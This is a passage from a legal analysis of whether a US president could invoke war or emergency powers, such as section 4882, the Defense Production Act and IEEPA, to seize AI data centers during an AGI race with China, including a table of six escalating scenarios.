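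The lawyers could add that the old rule assumes a country can survive the first attack. In 1787 an enemy fleet took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and a country that lost a battle could raise another army. If an AGI can help build its own successor, a lead of a few months might become permanent. The last chance to defend the country would then come during the race, before any attack. Existing law already includes a milder version of this idea. The right of self-defense covers imminent attacks, and section 4882, the law on seizing plants, applies even when war is only imminent.

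Government lawyers may be receptive. In *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, Anderson says the executive branch adapts its view of the war powers to the country's strategic needs. A major power can exploit small weaknesses quickly, so officials tolerate less risk than with a weaker enemy. He expects pressure for broader claims about self-defense, and perhaps even about prerogative, the idea that a leader may act outside the law to save the country. Anderson is writing about the use of military force, and he thinks presidents would do better to seek authorization from Congress. But a lawyer who had stretched self-defense to justify an early strike on China might also try to use it to justify action at a data center in Virginia.

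This is a serious argument for acting early. If AGI could do these things, a country would be reckless to prepare only after an attack. But the argument shows that losing the race could be as bad as losing a war, not that the race is a war. Franklin Roosevelt compared the Depression to a foreign invasion, and he still asked Congress for the powers he wanted.

### Problems with calling a race a war

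The start of such a war would be hard to date. It might have begun in October 2022, when the Commerce Department introduced broad controls on AI chips, or in August 2023, when Biden declared an emergency over Chinese technology. Nobody could say with confidence when it would end, because people disagree about what AGI is, and whichever country built it first would still have to stay ahead. These dates have legal consequences, for instance for military trials and for how long a president could keep control of a wire network.

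Like the AI race, the war against al-Qaeda has no clear end, but it began with an attack on a known date, and Congress authorized it within days. A president who called a competition a war would have neither an attack nor authorization from Congress, and could keep the resulting powers for as long as the competition lasted. Truman's emergency over communism, for example, lasted almost 28 years.

The war would also be difficult to limit to AI companies. Training a large model takes chips, electricity, cooling equipment and engineers, and the power stations need fuel. If the race is a war, a president could call almost any of these industries part of the war effort.

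The recent use of the Defense Production Act suggests that presidents would interpret "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million under the act for a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Trump had formally found that gas capacity was critical to American defense operations. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) also lists up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) lists a further sum of up to $150 million for refineries and fuel storage. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". These projects show how easily a president can describe an ordinary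 industry as essential to defense. But they involve subsidies, which companies are free to refuse, so they do not show that Trump would seize a pipeline.

A race that lasts for years also gives Congress time to vote. Congress created a government monopoly on atomic energy in 1946, when the danger was at least as new, and it put restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology into law in 2025. But Congress may still do nothing. Rozenshtein blames the dispute over Claude on Congress's failure to set rules for military AI, and its latest extension of the Defense Production Act lasts only ten weeks. A president could fairly complain about this, but if inaction by Congress created a war power, presidents would gain power whenever they failed to persuade Congress. That would contradict the steel case, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a president who had acted without authorization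 from Congress.

### When Congress has only hours

The argument that Congress has time to act fails in a sudden crisis. Suppose intelligence agencies tell the president at midnight that a Chinese AI system will begin disabling American early-warning satellites at dawn, and that the military can protect them only by using computing power in private data centers. Congress could not pass a law authorizing that in time.

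Here the president would have a good case for acting, because he would be responding to an expected attack rather than just a race. He might not need any inherent power, because officials could place a priority order under Title I the same night, and he could proclaim a threat of war, which would let him use the law on wire networks. If neither law covered what the military needed, he could cite the opinions of justices such as Harold Burton and Felix Frankfurter, who left room for emergencies in the steel case. He would have the best chance in court if he took only the computing power that the defense required, reported to Congress at once and returned the property as soon as Congress could decide.

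The exception is much weaker if China is only going to announce at dawn that it has built AGI. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so seizing a data center overnight would not win the race. A seizure meant to help the United States catch up can only work over a period in which Congress could meet many times.

A court would also want to know how reliable the warning was. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but within a few years satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. A company that challenged a seizure in late 2026 could cite the government's own statements, since Bessent had just said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. This would not settle the matter, because a country with worse chips can still build a dangerous model, but it would make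 it harder to argue that there was no time for a vote.

### Six steps from a race to a battle

In this example, an American company has a large data center in Virginia. The president orders it to give the military first claim on its computing power, the company refuses, and the president wants to take over the data center. Whether he can depends on what China has done. The table treats each event as if the others had not happened. "Statutory war triggers" mainly means a "threat of war," which allows a president to take over wire networks, and "imminent" war, which allows him to seize plants.

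| Event | War under the Constitution | Hostilities | Statutory war triggers | Declared emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race alone | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Very probably not | Yes |
| China steals a model's weights | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Very probably not | Yes |
| A cyberattack disables the data center | Probably not | Probably not | Threat: possible. Imminent: probably not | Yes |
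| A cyberattack kills people | Uncertain, depending on scale | Uncertain, unless American forces strike back | Threat: probable. Imminent: possible | Yes |
| A naval standoff over Taiwan | Probably not | Probable | Threat: very probable. Imminent: probable | Yes |
| An exchange of fire | Probable if the fighting continues | Yes | Threat: yes. Imminent: very probable | Yes |

No court has ruled on any of these events, so the answers are predictions. Those about the race and the theft are the most likely to be right, because every definition of war that the Supreme Court has used involves force. The answer in the emergency column is the same for every event because the president decides what to call an emergency, although a judge might one day ask whether a long-running race is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" under IEEPA.

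A "yes" has very different effects depending on the column:

- War under the Constitution lets the president fight, but does not by itself give him control of American companies.
- Hostilities give him no new power and start the 60-day limit.
- The statutory triggers are the ones that reach companies at home, through the laws on plants and wire networks.
- An emergency reaches only foreign-linked transactions, such as a Chinese investor's dealings in the company's shares.

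**The race alone.** The president can probably get the first thing he wants without any of these triggers, because Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. If the company refused, prosecutors could charge it with a crime. But the president could not seize the data center under the act, because that power expired in 1953. The nearest substitute would be an order giving the military most of the center's capacity while the company kept running it. The company would argue that this amounted to a seizure, and it is unclear who would win.

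**Theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A theft could erase an American lead overnight, but it would still be spying. Soviet spies stole American atomic bomb designs in the 1940s, which helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. The United States responded by prosecuting people such as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiracy to commit espionage. Today the president could also freeze the thieves' property under the 2015 cyber emergency. If the theft were part of a longer campaign of attacks, the military could disrupt the hackers' computers abroad under the 2018 defense law. None of this would let him take the data center, whose owner would be the victim.

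**A cyberattack that disables the data center.** Suppose Chinese code turns off the cooling system and the chips overheat, ruining the equipment but hurting nobody. The Defense Department's test compares the effects of code with those of a missile. Under that test, this attack might count as a use of force, but merely locking the computers probably would not. One ruined data center still falls far short of the sustained fighting in the Supreme Court's cases. The attack also resembles what Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges, so an American president would find it awkward to call it the start of a war.

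This is the first event that gives the president a plausible argument under a war statute. If he expected further attacks, he could proclaim a threat of war and claim the power over wire networks. The company would reply that a data center for training AI does calculations and is not a facility for wire communication, and it might well be right.

**A cyberattack that kills people.** Now the code cuts off electricity across northern Virginia in January, and forty people die. The president could respond with force without waiting for Congress because this is an attack on American territory. It is less certain whether a war exists. If the attacks continued, a court could easily conclude that a foreign country was pursuing its aims by force. One attack and one reprisal might look more like the brief clashes that presidents have treated as less than war. The president might also need several days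 to establish who was responsible, because hackers use other people's equipment to hide their identity.

The American response to a cyberattack could matter more than the attack itself. Government lawyers doubt that a cyberattack alone amounts to hostilities, but an American missile strike on a Chinese base would clearly qualify. The strike would also make a larger war much more likely, and the president could then say that war was imminent and use section 4882 against the company. In the steel case, Robert Jackson warned about presidents sending troops abroad to gain power at home. His warning would apply if a president could trigger these powers with his own reprisal, but a judge would find it hard to say so while the country was mourning the dead.

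**A naval standoff over Taiwan.** Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a conflict there would directly affect the race. Suppose Chinese warships begin stopping merchant ships bound for the island, and the president sends destroyers to escort the merchant ships. The two fleets aim their weapons at each other, but nobody fires. This is not yet a war under the Constitution, because neither side has used force against the other. If the president wanted to fire first, even the executive branch's own test would probably require him to get Congress's approval. Anderson argues that the test is likely to constrain presidents more against a major power than it has against weaker enemies.

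Under the domestic laws, though, the standoff is better evidence of an imminent war than the deadly blackout, even though nobody has died in it, because two fleets are ready to fight and one mistake could start a battle. This step is the most likely to change the answer for the company in Virginia. The president could order computing power under section 4882 and, if the company refused, try to take possession of the data center. A judge might decide that war was not close enough, and the company could argue that a data center is not a plant that makes military supplies. The second objection seems more serious, since Congress wrote the law with factories in mind. The deployment might also start the 60-day limit on keeping the ships in the confrontation.

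**An exchange of fire.** A Chinese missile hits one of the destroyers and kills twenty sailors, and American forces sink the ship that launched it. These are hostilities under any definition. If the fighting continues, it is probably also a war, since the Supreme Court treated limited battles at sea as war in *Bas v. Tingy*. But if both sides stopped after an hour, the Office of Legal Counsel could say that the clash was too short to be a war in the constitutional sense. The president's lawyers would then have an incentive to tell Congress that the fighting was minor while telling the company that it was serious.

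Once fighting began, IEEPA would allow the president to confiscate the property of foreigners involved in the hostilities. The Alien Enemies Act would probably still not apply, because Congress would not have declared war and the battle would have taken place thousands of miles from American territory. The president's case for using Section 4882 would be at its strongest, although the company could still argue that the law does not cover data centers. If a judge agreed, the president would have only inherent power to rely on, which was not enough for Truman to keep the steel mills during a much larger war.
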